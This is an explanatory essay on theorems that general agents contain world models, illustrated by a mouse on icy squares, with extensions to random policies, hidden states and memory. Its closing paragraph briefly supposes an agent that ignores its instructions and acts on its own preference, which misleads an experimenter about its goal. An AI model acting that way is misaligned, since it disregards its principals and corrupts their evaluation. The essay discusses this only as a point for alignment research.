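Rodney Brooks's robots pursued simple goals without a central model of the world, but it remained unclear whether an agent that can do almost anything people ask could manage without such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions it could not. Their result covers many different goals in a single world. Altair's list of open problems includes proving a close variant, that a system must model its world to succeed in many different worlds.

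They make four main assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The chance P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the state of the world completely, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
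- For every goal with a depth of up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate P̂ of every one of these chances, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The full set of estimates is a world model, because someone could use it to predict the outcome of any series of actions. The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The proof covers every agent that meets the conditions, including ones nobody has built. Experiments on particular agents could not establish the result for all of them, since the next agent might be different.

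### Reading the ice from the mouse

The mouse on the icy floor shows how the method works. When it tries to go right from the middle square, it lands on the right with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the left. The mouse knows this but the experimenter doesn't. She gives it a goal with two options. Both require it to try going right from the middle ten times, walking back after each try. One option requires it to land on the right at most k times, and the other more than k times. The mouse commits to "at most" by moving left first, or to "more than" by moving right first.

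| Limit k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | A perfect mouse's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | right |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | right |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | left |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | left |

The experimenter raises k until the mouse switches, which happens at 8. Her estimate is (k − ½) divided by the number of tries, or 7.5/10 = 0.75. She was lucky to get it exactly right, because a perfect mouse would switch at 8 for any chance between about 0.74 and 0.84. Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem allows an error of up to 0.14. With 1,000 tries the limit is 0.014.

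Suppose the mouse is only guaranteed to do at least 80% as well as possible, so δ is 0.2. When k is 7, the worse option is 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, so the mouse may choose it. The experimenter might then see the switch at 7 and estimate 0.65. The mouse might also switch at 8, as a perfect mouse would, but a switch at any other limit would break the guarantee.

Rare events are harder to detect. Suppose the ice has a 1% chance of cracking at each try, and the experimenter asks about cracks instead. With ten tries, a perfect mouse bets on "at most k" cracks even when k is zero. It would make the same bet for any chance up to about 6.7%, so the experimenter learns only that the chance is no higher than that. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent needn't have learned about very unlikely outcomes. These may include the disasters safety researchers most want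 it to foresee.

They also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only the next step. A mouse that only has to be on the right after one move will go right whether its chance of success is 0.51 or 0.99, as long as going left is worse. A theory built up from simple systems might therefore miss the knowledge required to plan several steps ahead for many different goals, because a system with one immediate goal can do without it.

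### A model that the agent may not use

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agent uses such a model to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. Someone could extract the probability of each next state from the table, but the agent would choose its actions without predicting those states.

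Marom and colleagues' robot had a similar gap between the information its neurons contained and the information its steering program used. To find out how an agent chooses its actions, researchers still have to look inside it and intervene, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. The theorem's advantage is that it requires no access to the network, so it could apply to a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

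### Random choices and hidden states

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for many agents, which choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its bound on the error is looser. With a perfect mouse, the bound rises from 0.14 to 0.31 for ten tries on the ice, and from 0.014 to 0.018 for 1,000 tries. The new proof also requires δ to be below one half, because a mouse that tossed a coin between the two options would always do at least half as well as possible, but its choices would reveal nothing about the ice.

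The extension to partial observation holds even if the agent sees nothing. In complete darkness, the mouse never knows which square it is on. It can still commit to an option and then move at random until it has tried going right from the middle ten times. It won't know when this has happened, but there is no time limit. Its chance of success depends only on its first choice, so it still has to know the odds.

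Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains how much it depends on the choice of goals. The agent needs to reason only at the first step, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for being slow.

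In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) sets goals in which the agent bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. Nayebi also requires the agent to do well only on average across a set of tests, not on every goal. Nayebi says that good performance under partial observation doesn't generally reveal how the hidden world works, while Cifuentes proves that it does. The two results are compatible because Cifuentes's agent is judged on hidden states it may never see.

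Under Nayebi's conditions, a successful agent must have a memory. Suppose a mouse sees someone put cheese on the left or the right, and then a screen comes down so that both cases look the same. The cheese stays where it was put 90% of the time. A mouse that remembers can find it 90% of the time, but one whose memory is the same in both cases must act the same way in both, so it finds the cheese 50% of the time on average. Any mouse that does much better than 50% must have kept some record of what it saw.

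Even perfect betting may not show how confident the agent is. A mouse would bet on the left whether it was 60% or 90% sure. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and repeats the choice with many odds. The odds at which the agent switches to the lottery reveal its estimate. These results depend on the tests, and Nayebi notes that no such theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

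### Agents that are good at only some things

A more serious objection concerns competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is unreliable on some goals it could reach, one can construct a different world in which the same policy would meet the performance standard. An observer who has only the policy then can't tell which world is the real one, so the policy underdetermines what the agent knows as well as how it works. The paper argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps, such as bottlenecks, and offers guarantees for those steps.

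*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also proves that an agent encodes a partial world model, not necessarily a complete one, if it can solve tasks of some depth drawn from a fixed distribution. The proof, like that of Richens and colleagues, assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random.

Nobody has shown that a large language model meets the original conditions. GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes in larger mazes, so it seems least reliable on the long goals that matter most to the theorem. δ is also hard to measure because it compares the agent's success with the best possible success, which an experimenter can calculate only if she knows how the world works. She can know this in a small simulated world, but rarely in the real one.

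### What each method can check

Richens and colleagues built such a world to test their method. It had 20 states and 5 actions, and they trained 110 agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions in any useful way. A simplified version of the method still worked. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 for the least experienced agents tested on short goals to 0.03 for the most experienced agents tested on long goals. This suggested that reliability on average might be enough, and Nayebi later proved a bound for agents that are reliable on average, though for somewhat different goals.

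The experiment can't show that capable agents need world models, because Richens and colleagues gave every agent an explicit one. This meant they knew what the method should find, as they would with a planted goal. The proof also covers agents that weren't given a model, while the built agents are evidence that the method still works when agents sometimes fail.

Small agents can also refute a conjecture that is too broad. Vehicle 2b reaches a lamp without any way of predicting what its movements will do, so not everything that reliably reaches a target contains a world model. A simple case can also show that a theorem proves less than its title suggests. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that, under strong assumptions, it proves only that the regulator doesn't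 act at random. A heater that is always on could qualify as a good regulator if constant heat happened to keep the room steady, although it models nothing.

Theorems can help researchers decide which features of a built or trained agent are accidental. If a version of the Sokoban network were trained to achieve many different arrangements of boxes and did so reliably enough, its policy would have to contain information about what each push does. The proof doesn't require path channels or a search from both ends, so researchers shouldn't expect to find them in every capable agent.

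Nayebi makes this idea more precise for memory. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more distinctions than the tests require, their memories must match apart from the labels. One mouse might store "cheese on the left" as a high number and another as a low one, but both must store the difference. Real networks may well remember more than they need, so two of them could still differ in many other ways.

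None of these theorems identifies an agent's goal. Richens and colleagues say that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can help to reveal the third, and their own method starts from a known goal. Alignment researchers can often see what a model does but aren't sure what goal it is pursuing. If the mouse on the ice ignored its instructions and always moved left first because it liked that side, the experimenter would conclude that going right hardly ever works. She would discover her mistake only by testing the ice herself or by noticing how often the mouse failed.
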